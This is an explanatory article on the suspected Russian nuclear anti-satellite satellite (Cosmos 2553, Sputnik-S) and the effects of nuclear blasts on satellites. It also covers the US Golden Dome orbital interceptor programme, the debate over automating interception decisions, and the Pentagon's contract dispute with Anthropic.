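Much of the suspicion began with Cosmos 2553, a satellite that anyone with a good radar can track. Russia launched it on 5 February 2022, less than three weeks before invading Ukraine, into an orbit about 2,000 km up. *Russian Nuclear Weapons in Space?* (Schneider and Süß, 2025) describes this as an otherwise unused region where operators normally leave only dead satellites. Radiation there is much stronger than at 500 to 600 km, where most satellites fly. Russia says it chose the orbit to test how materials and electronics withstand radiation. The US government does not believe this, because it considers the radiation there too weak for the endurance tests Russia describes.

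American officials told Reuters that Cosmos 2553 tests technology for a weapon, according to The Jerusalem Post, but they do not claim that it is a weapon itself. It is also thought to gather intelligence by radar. American media, citing government sources, have reported that it carries a dummy warhead. Schneider and Süß point out that this would be strong evidence against Russia's explanation if true, but nobody can identify a satellite's payload by looking at it from outside. Stein suggests that Russia may have wanted to see how electronics cope with a long stay near the Van Allen belts, the zones of radiation around the Earth. A bomb meant to stay in orbit for years would need electronics that can withstand this radiation, but so would many harmless satellites. Stein also writes of a Russian decision to test a "nuclear armed satellite" in orbit, which goes well beyond what the American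 government has said.

In May 2024 the tracking company Slingshot Aerospace noticed that the brightness of Cosmos 2553 had begun to vary, as happens when a spinning object reflects sunlight unevenly. LeoLabs, which uses radar, found anomalies that November and by December had "high confidence" that the satellite was tumbling. CSIS concluded that it had probably stopped working, though Slingshot's later observations suggested that it might have stabilised. Apart from the satellite's orbit, the tumbling is the best-documented fact about it, but it is not evidence of what the satellite was for.

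### What American officials have said since 2024

The accusation became public on 14 February 2024, when Mike Turner, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, asked President Biden to declassify information about a Russian threat. A month later, PISM's *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities* (2024) noted that the disclosures gave too little detail to show whether the satellite would have a nuclear warhead or only nuclear propulsion. White House officials eventually confirmed that they meant a nuclear weapon, according to The Space Review's *Russian research on space nukes and alternative counterspace weapons (part 1)*. Putin replied in February that Russia was categorically against nuclear weapons in space. In April, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on them.

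In July 2024, DIA director Jeff Kruse said the agency had followed Russia's plans "for almost a decade" and thought the Russians were "getting close", as Pravda Ukrainy's *Russia, China taking space into dangerous territory, US says* reported. In March 2025, the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment described a new Russian satellite meant to carry a nuclear weapon, according to the Greek newspaper Naftemporiki.

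Statements from 2026 were often weaker. Ron Lerch, a Space Force intelligence officer, said in March only that there was "information to suggest" that Russia had pursued such a capability, according to ISS Tracker's *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems* (2026). In April General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told a podcast of reports that the Russians were "potentially thinking about" placing such a weapon in orbit, according to Fox News. The Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026) omits "potentially" and refers to a plan in its headline. But in a written statement to the Senate, Whiting listed Russia's pursuit of the weapon among threats he described as "current operational realities".

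The DIA was blunt again in *Challenges to Security in Space*, released on 26 October 2026: "Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon" (quoted in David, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, 2026). The agency added that an explosion could be tailored to affect satellites in most orbits, including those used for navigation. Peter Garretson of the American Foreign Policy Council told David that the explicit statement about the nuclear satellite was the most significant improvement on earlier editions. The assessment's information dates from July 2026 at the latest, according to The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026), so it cannot confirm or contradict the warnings that followed in November.

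### The reports about Sputnik-S

On 23 November 2026, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported in a joint investigation that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite by the end of the year. The satellite, reportedly named Sputnik-S, had supposedly stood fully built in the Moscow area for several years. Some NATO states had exchanged warnings in early November that a launch was expected within the next 60 days. The German military's space command thought it could come in December.

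In *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis (2026) examined how the German outlets had worded and sourced their claims. He found three versions of the central claim: Russia "could" launch the satellite, Western services "assume" that it intends to, and Russia "apparently plans" to. Intelligence analysts choose such words carefully and usually add how confident they are, but the German stories did not preserve the original wording. One of the reporters attributed the information to security and defence experts in Western intelligence services, without saying whether the team had read the warnings or only heard about them. The American columnist David Ignatius had already used the satellite's name in December 2024.

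The German government neither confirmed nor denied the story. Its spokesman said that it took the reports "very seriously" but saw no "immediate threat", according to stol.it's *Merz* (2026). He also said that on 3 November the National Security Council had discussed a changed security situation in space. That timing fits the reported date of the warnings, though the council's deliberations are secret. News.at's *Russland bereitet womöglich Atomwaffe für den Weltraum vor* (2026) reported that military experts did not find the reports new.

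Russia's embassy in Berlin said it had no information about the matter and called the allegations part of a propaganda campaign, according to Presse Augsburg. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the articles used words like "allegedly" so often that they were hard to take seriously, RMF24 reported. His complaint about the sourcing is fair, but Russian officials also dismissed accurate American warnings before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so their denials are weak evidence too.

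By 5 December 2026 nobody had publicly reported a launch of Sputnik-S. La Nouvelle Tribune's *En pleine guerre en Ukraine, la Russie lance des engins militaires spatiaux* (2026) lists two launches of Soyuz-2.1b rockets from the Plesetsk military spaceport since the start of November. The first, on 7 November, came 16 days before the German outlets described the satellite as still in storage. The second, on 3 December, carried spacecraft for the defence ministry, which appear to have been communications satellites. The Russian company Bureau 1440 announced the same day that its third batch of satellites had reached orbit, according to Sputnik's *Russia Launches 3rd Group of Bureau 1440 Satellites Into Orbit* (2026). UA.News' *Russia has launched a new batch of Rassvet satellites* (2026) also reports this and puts the number at about 16. The satellites belong to Rassvet, a communications network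 Russia is building as an alternative to the American Starlink. An online tracker had published the launch window in advance.

The 60 days end in early January 2027. If Russia has not launched the satellite by then, the warnings may have been wrong, or Russia may have cancelled or delayed the launch because the warnings became public.

### Tracking, assertion and inference

Independent tracking shows that Cosmos 2553 is in an unusual orbit and has probably tumbled. The alarming claims about a weapons programme, a dummy warhead, a finished satellite near Moscow and a planned launch all come from governments or unnamed officials. The link between Cosmos 2553 and a future weapon is inferred from the satellite's orbit and from intelligence that the public has not seen.

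There is some independent evidence of Russian interest. The Space Review traced academic and laboratory research in Russia on nuclear explosions in space, including computer simulations from an institute in Moscow. Russia also has a plausible motive. Stein reviewed articles in *Military Thought*, a journal tied to the Russian defence ministry, whose contributors worry about large Western constellations such as Starlink and regard them as legitimate targets. A state attacking such a constellation one satellite at a time would run out of missiles long before it destroyed them all. But the research on nuclear explosions is weak evidence of a weapon, because any country with satellites has reason to study how such an explosion would affect them, and American scientists also publish on the subject.

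Repetition of the claim by several governments supports it less than it seems to, because NATO members share intelligence. A German warning and an American one may come from the same intercepted message or informant. *Atomwaffen im All*, a commentary in the German newspaper taz, notes that all intelligence services communicate strategically and that outsiders cannot tell how much this shaped the Sputnik-S story. Major General Armin Fleischmann, one of the officers quoted in the investigation, used it to argue for German "counterspace capabilities", according to Interfax-Ukraine. He was therefore not a disinterested witness, though this does not make the warning false.

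The claims are also not fully consistent. The DIA wrote in October that Russia "is developing" the satellite, while the German outlets reported that it had been complete for years. Both could be true if the spacecraft is ready but the warhead, or its integration with the spacecraft, is not. Schneider and Süß raised another possibility in 2025, that Russia wants only to keep the option of deploying such a weapon later, a purpose that a finished satellite in storage would serve well.

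Russia probably has a programme of this kind, since American officials from two administrations have said so publicly for almost three years. There is much less evidence that a complete weapon is being held near Moscow, and the December date is based on a warning whose wording nobody has published.

### How a nuclear explosion disables satellites

Near the ground, air absorbs a nuclear bomb's X-rays, and their energy goes into the fireball and blast wave. Space has almost no air, so about 70 per cent of the bomb's energy leaves as X-rays travelling in straight lines. They heat a satellite's surface so abruptly that material can flake off its solar panels, according to Aerospace America.

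This prompt radiation weakens with the square of the distance. The energy reaching each square metre is 0.7*Y*/(4π*R*²), where *Y* is the energy of the explosion and *R* is the distance. For one megaton, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, it falls to 40 joules per square metre at roughly 2,400 km. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats that amount as enough to disable a satellite permanently. A satellite in geostationary orbit would receive about 1/200 of that amount from a one-megaton explosion in low orbit, although a specialist quoted by Aerospace America says that the explosion would damage any satellite in sight of it, even at that distance.

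The slower effect is far more destructive. The fragments of split uranium or plutonium atoms are radioactive and emit fast electrons for some time. The Earth's magnetic field traps many of these electrons. Each one spirals along a field line towards a pole, turns back where the field is strong enough, and bounces between the hemispheres while drifting around the planet. Within hours the electrons form an artificial radiation belt, and every satellite whose orbit crosses it passes through it repeatedly.

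Each passage adds to the radiation dose a satellite's electronics absorb. The radiation leaves charge in a chip's insulating layers. This charge gradually shifts the voltages at which the chip's transistors switch, until the chip fails. Engineers measure the dose in rads, and 1,000 rads (one krad) equal 10 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram. Metal shielding helps, but adds weight and cost. Schneider and Süß note that satellites in low orbit have the least protection, because natural radiation there is mild and operators replace them every five to seven years.

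Whether an electron stays trapped depends on the weakest part of the magnetic field along its drift. Over the South Atlantic the field is unusually weak, so electrons dip closer to the Earth before they turn back, and those that dip below about 120 km are lost in the atmosphere. If the electrons fly off equally in all directions, the fraction that stays trapped is √(1 − *B*/*B*c), where *B* is the field strength where the electrons start and *B*c is the lowest field strength at 120 km anywhere along their drift. This fraction is 71 per cent when *B* is half of *B*c, 32 per cent when *B* is 90 per cent of *B*c, and zero when *B* is larger than *B*c.

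Where the explosion happens matters as much as its size. Petersen and colleagues found that a one-megaton explosion at 500 km over parts of the Indian Ocean and Indonesia would leave no lasting radiation belt, because the electrons would drift to the South Atlantic and hit the atmosphere there. An explosion over the South Atlantic would produce one of the strongest belts.

### Starfish Prime

The United States discovered much of this by accident. On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, it exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 km above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. The electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that induces currents in wires, put out hundreds of streetlights in Honolulu, more than 1,300 km away. Die Presse's *Was Putins Kalkül hinter Nuklearwaffen im Weltall sein könnte* reports that the pulse also set off burglar alarms and cut telephone connections.

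Starfish Prime damaged or destroyed a third of the satellites in low orbit within seven months, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. There were only about two dozen satellites at the time, so a third is about eight. One of them was Telstar, the first commercial communications satellite. It was launched the day after the test, so the initial flash cannot have harmed it. The radiation belt must have done much of the damage, though Soviet nuclear tests in space that autumn added to the radiation. Some of the electrons from Starfish Prime stayed in orbit for several years.

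Starfish Prime is good evidence that a nuclear explosion in space can create a lasting radiation belt. It is a poor guide to how much of a modern fleet the belt would disable, because the satellites of 1962 were simple and today's chips vary in how much radiation they tolerate.

### A simulation with today's satellites

In November 2026, Petersen and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton published a computer simulation of how a nuclear explosion in space would affect 13,306 objects in low Earth orbit, nearly all active satellites. It used the objects' real orbits on 14 January 2026 and a one-megaton explosion 500 km above the South Atlantic. Half of the energy came from fission, or about 7 × 10²⁵ split atoms. In the central case, each split atom released 1.29 electrons high enough to be caught, and 47 per cent of those stayed trapped. The simulation moved every satellite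 along its orbit in 20-minute steps for a year and added up the radiation dose behind 2 mm of aluminium.

The X-rays immediately disabled 383 objects, or 2.9 per cent. The radiation belt caused the remaining losses. At its most intense, it delivered about 30 rads per second, so a satellite that stayed there would reach the 40 krad limit in 22 minutes. Because satellites cross the belt for only part of each orbit, half of them reached that limit after 1.9 days.

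The researchers repeated the calculation for smaller explosions and for satellites that tolerate three times the dose. Each percentage is the share of the fleet disabled.

| Yield | Dose that disables a satellite | After 1 day | After 1 week | After 30 days | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton | 40 krad | 25% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 megaton | 120 krad | 6% | 72% | 99% | 99.8% |
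| 100 kilotons | 40 krad | 0.5% | 11% | 87% | 99% |
| 100 kilotons | 120 krad | 0.3% | 2% | 14% | 97% |
| 10 kilotons | 40 krad | 0% | 0.1% | 5% | 92% |
| 10 kilotons | 120 krad | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 19% |

The largest uncertainty is how long the radioactive fragments stay above the atmosphere, because electrons released lower down are lost. The researchers tried 2 seconds, 20 seconds and six months, and regard six months as an extreme upper limit. With a one-megaton explosion and the 40-krad limit, 90 per cent of the fleet had failed after 10.4 days in the 2-second case, 4.1 days in the 20-second case and 2.1 days in the six-month case. These results span about eight days, which matters little to anyone who depends on the satellites.

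The choice of location matters more. The researchers picked a place over the South Atlantic where the belt would be especially strong, and elsewhere the peak dose rate can be more than a hundred times lower. An attacker could choose the same place, since a satellite in a steeply tilted orbit regularly passes over it. But nobody outside Russia knows what orbit Sputnik-S would use. If it flew at 2,000 km, as Cosmos 2553 does, the electrons would start on different field lines, and the published figures would not apply.

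The dose tolerance figures are also crude. The researchers assumed that 90 per cent of satellites are civilian and fail at 10 krad, while the other 10 per cent are military and fail at 300 krad. They averaged these limits to about 40 krad and applied the result to every satellite. With separate limits, the civilian satellites would fail sooner than in the simulation, and the military ones, which matter most for how the United States would respond, would probably last for weeks.

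### How the losses compare with Space Command's estimate

Whiting has given a slower timetable. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he expects about a third of the satellites in low orbit to fail within the first hours or days, and the rest gradually over the following months. The simulation closely matches his estimate for the first third, which fails between the first and third days in the central case, but it shows 98 per cent of the fleet gone after a week.

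No row of the table matches both parts of Whiting's estimate. In rows where losses stretch over months, such as the one for 100 kilotons, hardly any satellites fail in the first few days. His estimate would fit better if the satellites varied in hardness, with poorly shielded ones failing at once and tougher ones much later. Whiting may also have had another yield or location in mind, but he mentions neither in the remarks quoted in the German reports. According to Defense One (2026), Space Command has held a wargame on the subject with other government bodies, including NASA, but did not disclose the findings.

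Schneider and Süß cite a US government study that is harder to reconcile with the simulation. In that study, an explosion of only 10 to 20 kilotons in low orbit immediately affects 5 to 10 per cent of all satellites. In the simulation, the X-rays from a 10-kiloton explosion disable less than 0.1 per cent, because their lethal range falls to about 240 km. The study's figure may include temporary faults, which Petersen and colleagues did not count.

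If satellites failed over several months, operators could steer them down into the atmosphere while they still responded to commands. Losses on the simulated scale within a week would leave thousands of dead satellites that could no longer avoid one another.

### Collisions and replacement

Before the explosion, active satellites avoid each other and most of the larger debris. In the simulation, the average time until a collision somewhere in low orbit falls from about 250 days to about 4 days within two weeks of the explosion. Petersen and colleagues expect about 19 collisions in the first year, compared with about one without the explosion, and 26 over ten years, compared with 12.

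These numbers are much smaller than popular accounts of runaway debris suggest. Schneider and Süß write that the explosion would destroy satellites within about 80 km and create countless fragments. But low orbit is so sparse that even if all 13,306 objects flew between 500 and 600 km, a sphere 80 km in radius would contain on average less than one. Most of the debris would come from the later collisions, and the radiation would disable hundreds of satellites for each one that a collision destroyed.

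Thin air at lower altitudes slows dead satellites until they burn up, so collisions become less frequent. About 5,600 of the disabled satellites remain in orbit after one year and 2,100 after ten. The forecast depends on air density, which varies with the Sun's activity. When the researchers kept the atmosphere artificially thin for the whole decade, collisions rose to 477. They left out fragments smaller than 10 cm, which can still wreck a satellite.

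Replacement satellites would have to survive in the same belt. RAND's *The Effects of High Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non Military Satellites* (2025) warns that operators might therefore be unable to restore a constellation quickly. According to Schneider and Süß, the US government assumes that low orbit would be unusable for a year, and experts consider even that optimistic.

Russia would lose its own satellites in low orbit too, including the Rassvet network it has just begun to build. The comment in taz calls it very unlikely that Russia would take that risk. This is a stronger argument against using the weapon than against deploying it, because a weapon in orbit could serve as a threat without exploding. The argument would also be weaker in a war that Russia was losing, since Western forces depend more on satellites than Russian forces do.

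### What would set it off

The satellite would not be autonomous if people on the ground detonated its warhead with a coded signal, which is the simplest arrangement. It would carry no crew, but it would need no guidance to stay in orbit and would not search for targets. People would determine what it hit by choosing the orbit and the moment of detonation, and the radiation would harm friend and enemy alike. Stein recounts that Soviet engineers planned something similar in the 1980s with Kamin, a project for orbital mines that a ground station would have detonated on command.

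The satellite would also be easier to control than Poseidon. Radio works well in space, so Russia could check the satellite's condition, change its instructions or disarm it. Contact would not necessarily be constant, because a single ground station can contact a satellite at 2,000 km for at most half an hour of each orbit, which lasts a little over two hours. Russia could fill the gaps with more stations, ships or relay satellites.

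The warhead could also have an automatic trigger, but this is speculation, since none of the public claims about Sputnik-S includes one. Such a trigger could detonate the warhead at a preset time, when contact with the ground had been lost for too long, or when a sensor detected an approaching object. A designer might want one because an enemy could jam the signal from the ground or try to destroy the satellite first. According to ZDFheute's *Medienberichte*, the DIA believes that probably nobody could prevent the weapon's use once it was in orbit, but Russia cannot be sure of that. An automatic trigger could also set off the warhead by mistake if an antenna broke or a piece of debris came close. Neither a preset timer nor a simple sensor would require AI.

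Some Russian officers want more automation in orbit. In a 2023 article in *Military Thought*, summarised by Stein, S. A. Kovalev and colleagues argued that fighting in space demands more precision than a human pilot can manage. They expect combat spacecraft to be highly automated, perhaps fully automatic, with people able to intervene. But they were writing about spacecraft that manoeuvre and fight, and a bomb that waits for a signal needs much less automation. There is no public evidence that Cosmos 2553 or Sputnik-S uses AI, and no such claim appears in the DIA's published statements about the satellite or in the German reports.

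## Contracts for American interceptors in orbit

An interceptor in orbit has to reach a rising missile within about three minutes of the missile's launch. American engineers have worked on this problem since 1983, when President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles. Early SDI designs put many interceptors on each of several hundred large satellites, which the Soviet Union could have destroyed one at a time. Later in the 1980s, physicists led by Lowell Wood at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California proposed Brilliant Pebbles, a system of thousands of small interceptors that would orbit separately.

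### Brilliant Pebbles and Parnas's objection

Each pebble would have been about a metre long, with its own sensors and computer. Once a commander had activated the constellation, each pebble would have searched for rocket plumes, calculated whether it could reach a missile, and steered into it without instructions from the ground. The pebbles would therefore have been autonomous weapons, with people deciding only when to activate them.

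SDI made Brilliant Pebbles the core of its plans in 1990, with about 4,600 interceptors. The following year, as the Soviet threat shrank, the government cut the number to about 1,000. None of the three flight tests between 1990 and 1992 fully succeeded, and the Clinton administration cancelled the project in 1993. Some of its technology flew to the Moon in 1994 on a probe called Clementine. The probe mapped the surface for two months, and then a computer fault fired its thrusters until the fuel ran out.

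David Parnas, a Canadian computer scientist, had already argued that nobody could trust the software for such a defence. He joined an SDI panel on computing in 1985, resigned that June, and published his reasons as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Engineers normally come to trust a program by writing down what it must do, testing it in the conditions it will face, and correcting the faults that users find. Parnas argued that none of this was possible for a missile defence. The designers would not know what Soviet missiles and decoys looked like, because the Soviet Union would hide them and could change them. No test could reproduce a mass nuclear attack, and the first real use might be over in half an hour, too soon to correct a mistake.

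An accident in the 1991 Gulf War illustrates the problem. An American Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours without a restart. By then a tiny rounding error had put its clock out by a third of a second, so the radar looked for an incoming Iraqi missile more than half a kilometre from its real position. The missile killed 28 American soldiers the day before corrected software reached the base.

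After Parnas left the panel, it concluded that the software was feasible if the weapons worked mostly independently, so that one fault could not disable them all. Brilliant Pebbles applied this idea almost to its limit. Parnas was not persuaded, because the weapons would still have to coordinate to avoid several chasing the same missile. Other defenders of SDI replied that a shield need not be perfect to deter an attack. That is a fair answer, but accepting it means giving up Reagan's original hope of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

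Launching a kilogram into orbit costs far less than it did in 1985, and companies now build satellites by the thousand. American ground-based interceptors have hit test targets in space, though only in 12 of 21 attempts by the end of 2023. Machine learning can partly make up for the lack of a description of the enemy's weapons, because software can learn to recognise objects from examples. But nobody has recordings of a mass missile attack, so engineers would have to train the software largely on simulations built on their own guesses about the enemy's decoys. Engineers can now prove mathematically that much larger programs meet their specifications, but this does not help if the specification is wrong. They still cannot fully test such a system or repair it during an attack.

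### What the Pentagon is paying for

President Donald Trump revived the idea of orbiting interceptors in an executive order of 27 January 2025. The planned shield, now called Golden Dome, would combine existing ground and sea defences with new sensors and weapons in space. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) traces the data centres that Golden Dome would place in orbit directly back to Brilliant Pebbles.

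Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, signed 20 agreements with 12 companies for space-based interceptors in late 2025 and early 2026, according to its *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*. The agreements are worth up to $3.2 billion in total and are "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract that avoids many of the usual procurement rules. The companies are to develop a large constellation in low Earth orbit that could attack missiles in the boost phase, while they coast through space, or while they glide back through the upper atmosphere. Space Systems Command wants to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028. It also says the country's defences "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence", but does not specify which parts would use it.

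The companies compete for prizes by passing four tests, or "gates", which General Michael Guetlein, the head of Golden Dome, described in August 2026. According to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, Gate One covers the design and testing of components. A company must then build something that can go into space at Gate Two, prove that it works there at Gate Three, and prove that it works as part of Golden Dome at Gate Four. The Pentagon will decide whether to buy the system only after Gate Four.

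ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, citing Bloomberg, gives a more detailed timetable. Prototypes would start flying in 2027, and later tests would fire interceptors into target areas in space. The final test, planned for 2029, would require an interceptor to detect and destroy a missile in flight. Purchases could begin in 2030. If this timetable is right, the demonstration promised for 2028 will not include a full interception.

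Guetlein said in August, before seeing the results, that Gate One had just closed and that all the companies looked set to continue. On 30 November Bloomberg reported that officials had dropped several companies for poor performance at the first milestone, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems were cut from the group writing software to control the constellation, and Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from the group developing the technology to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. Firefly was not among the 12 companies named in April, but it had bought one of them, SciTec, in 2025.

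SpaceX is still competing to build interceptor hardware. Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"* also lists Anduril, Lockheed Martin and True Anomaly among the remaining competitors. The report of the cuts relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not immediately comment. If it is accurate, three companies failed on early versions of the control software, the part that worried Parnas most.

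### An engagement, step by step

The programme has not published its design, but physics and officials' remarks suggest roughly how a boost-phase interception would work.

An interception would begin when infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's plume, perhaps half a minute after launch if there were clouds over the site. One satellite can measure only the direction of the plume, so at least two must observe it from different angles to fix its position. Repeated measurements then give its speed and heading. The missile is still accelerating and may turn, so any forecast of its path is rough and quickly goes out of date.

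The software must then identify what it is tracking. During the boost phase, the missile is a single bright object that has not yet released any decoys, which is the main advantage of attacking it so early. But a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile in its first minutes, and the world launched more than 300 rockets to orbit in 2025. Governments announce most launches in advance, which makes them easier to identify. After the motors burn out, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path through the vacuum of space, so sensors have to tell them apart by small differences in temperature or motion. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Pirate Wires that AI might distinguish a decoy from a warhead or the body of the missile, and choose which weapon to use.

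In a large attack, the software must also assign interceptors to missiles. Suppose interceptor A can reach either of two missiles, while B can reach only one of them. If the software sends A after the missile that B could have hit, the other gets through. Ten interceptors and ten missiles can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, but an efficient method from the 1950s can find the best pairing without AI. The problem is harder in practice because the missiles' tracks are uncertain and change every second, and some interceptors may miss.

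A person might approve each shot, which keeps a human in the loop, or approve a response to a whole attack. A person might also approve rules long before any attack and let the software fire under them, which makes the constellation an autonomous weapon.

Once released, the interceptor fires its own rocket and steers towards the missile using onboard sensors. The missile's exhaust plume is brighter than the missile itself, so the interceptor has to aim ahead of the brightest point it detects. The interceptor and missile may approach each other at 10 km per second, or 100 metres every hundredth of a second. No person could steer the interceptor at that speed, so the homing would be automatic even if someone had approved the shot. A hit might destroy the missile's rocket but leave the warhead intact, and the warhead would then fall short of its target, possibly on another country.

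### What a 30-second check would cost

Designers want to automate the permission step because waiting for a person's approval shortens an interceptor's reach. Suppose, using round numbers rather than the programme's own, that a missile burns for 180 seconds and the sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track it. An interceptor that averages 5 km per second has 135 seconds left and can reach a missile up to 675 km away. If a person takes 30 seconds to check the target before the interceptor leaves, its reach falls to 525 km. The area it covers is proportional to the square of its reach, so that area shrinks by about 40 per cent, and the defence needs about 1.65 times as many interceptors to cover the same ground.

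The last column of the table is the Earth's surface area divided by the area one interceptor covers. This is roughly the number of evenly spread interceptors needed in orbit for an average of one to be within reach of a given launch site.

| Human check | Time left to fly | Reach | Interceptors needed, compared with no check | Number in orbit for one to be in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 s | 675 km | 1 | about 360 |
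| 10 s | 125 s | 625 km | 1.17 times | about 420 |
| 30 s | 105 s | 525 km | 1.65 times | about 590 |
| 60 s | 75 s | 375 km | 3.24 times | about 1,150 |

If *T* is the time available and *d* is the delay from the check, the number of interceptors rises by a factor of (*T*/(*T* − *d*))². The interceptor's speed cancels out, so a faster interceptor lowers the total number but not the proportional increase. The missile's burn time matters much more. In Michael's example of 90 seconds, a 30-second check would require 2.25 times as many interceptors.

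The illustration leaves out the time an interceptor needs to accelerate and the way real constellations would concentrate their satellites over certain latitudes. It also assumes the check starts only when tracking is complete. If a person began checking while the track was still improving, this might delay the defence by only a few seconds, but the person would be judging poorer data.

### Who moves the slider

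In August, Guetlein said that commanders would be able to choose how much automation they wanted in the system, "from none to fully automated", because a fast-moving fight would eventually outpace people. On 14 September, the day the Air Force secretary disclosed that the United States has other weapons in orbit, Guetlein said the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift towards automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, compare this to a slider and object that nobody has said who moves it.

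They also ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then carry out alone, and what happens if a track could be either a launch or debris. An adversary might learn what changes the level of automation and exploit it. Their criticism carries some weight because they support Golden Dome and accept that nobody could approve every shot in a large attack. Guetlein's August remarks only partly answer their questions. He said that "the warfighter" would choose the level of automation, but he did not say how senior that person would be or what rules would apply.

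Another weakness is that the slider has to be set correctly before a missile launch, because the defence would not have time to move it afterwards. If it is set to full human approval in peacetime, the system will be at its slowest in a surprise attack. Keeping it near full automation would solve that problem, but the risk of a mistaken shot would then be at its highest every day.

Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend rules written in advance and rehearsed often. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger public warnings within seconds without anyone's approval. The comparison is useful but understates the risk of automating interception, because a false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes, while a false interception could destroy a rocket carrying another country's satellite, or even a crew.

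People make this kind of mistake too. In January 2024 an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, after arriving at the same time as a returning American drone. Gopalaswamy and Dant list this among cases where sensors detected the threat but the defence failed at the next step. They also complain that the government has bought sensors and interceptors but not yet "the decision". This seems too strong, since the competition includes control software and Gate Four is supposed to test the interceptors within the whole system. But the Pentagon has published no rules for when that software may fire the interceptors.

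Golden Dome will also have to coordinate far more than Brilliant Pebbles would have. Guetlein told Defense Daily that there should be "no seams" between the defences on land, at sea and in the air. The publication's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* quotes him describing the command software as a "glue layer" on top of the existing control systems. He wanted the software by the summer of 2026. Parnas's doubts about coordination apply more directly to Golden Dome than to Brilliant Pebbles, whose interceptors would mostly have acted alone.

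### The quarrel with Anthropic

Automated missile defence also came up in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contracts did not allow the military to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December 2025 Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them.

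People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei had answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The company called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports a defence official's slightly different account, in which the meeting took place in January and the weapon was an intercontinental missile.

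Michael's later account supports Anthropic on the main point. In a March 2026 podcast, he said the argument had partly been about Golden Dome and described a scenario with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He recalled Anthropic offering one exception for that case and another for drone swarms, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He rejected this approach because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years, and the Pentagon insisted on terms that allowed any lawful use. The two sides therefore seem to have agreed that AI could help with missile defence, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could keep a general ban with exceptions.

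They also gave different reasons for their views on autonomy. Michael argued that an automated shot in space carries little risk because the target is a weapon on its way to attack. His argument assumes the software has identified the target correctly. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that leading AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The statement does not mention missile defence or explain why the same systems would be reliable enough for it. One possible reason is that a failed interception may leave the defender no worse off than with no defence, while a drone that picks the wrong target on the ground may kill someone.

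It is not publicly known which step of an interception Claude would have handled. In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company defeated one designation in a California court in August but lost its challenge to the other in Washington at the end of September, and is contesting that ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

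### Cost, numbers and feasibility

Estimates of Golden Dome's cost differ by a factor of more than six. In April, Guetlein (2026) told senators in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* that the system would cost about $185 billion through 2035. In May, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly meeting Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. It attributed about 70 per cent of acquisition costs to the orbiting interceptors.

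According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the estimate assumes 7,800 interceptors that could engage only ten missiles at once, or 780 in orbit for each missile. In the illustration above, about 360 interceptors are enough to keep one within reach of a missile, but firing two at each missile in case one misses would require twice as many. In 2025 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that defending against ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors. These figures depend heavily on how long the missile burns and how fast the interceptor flies.

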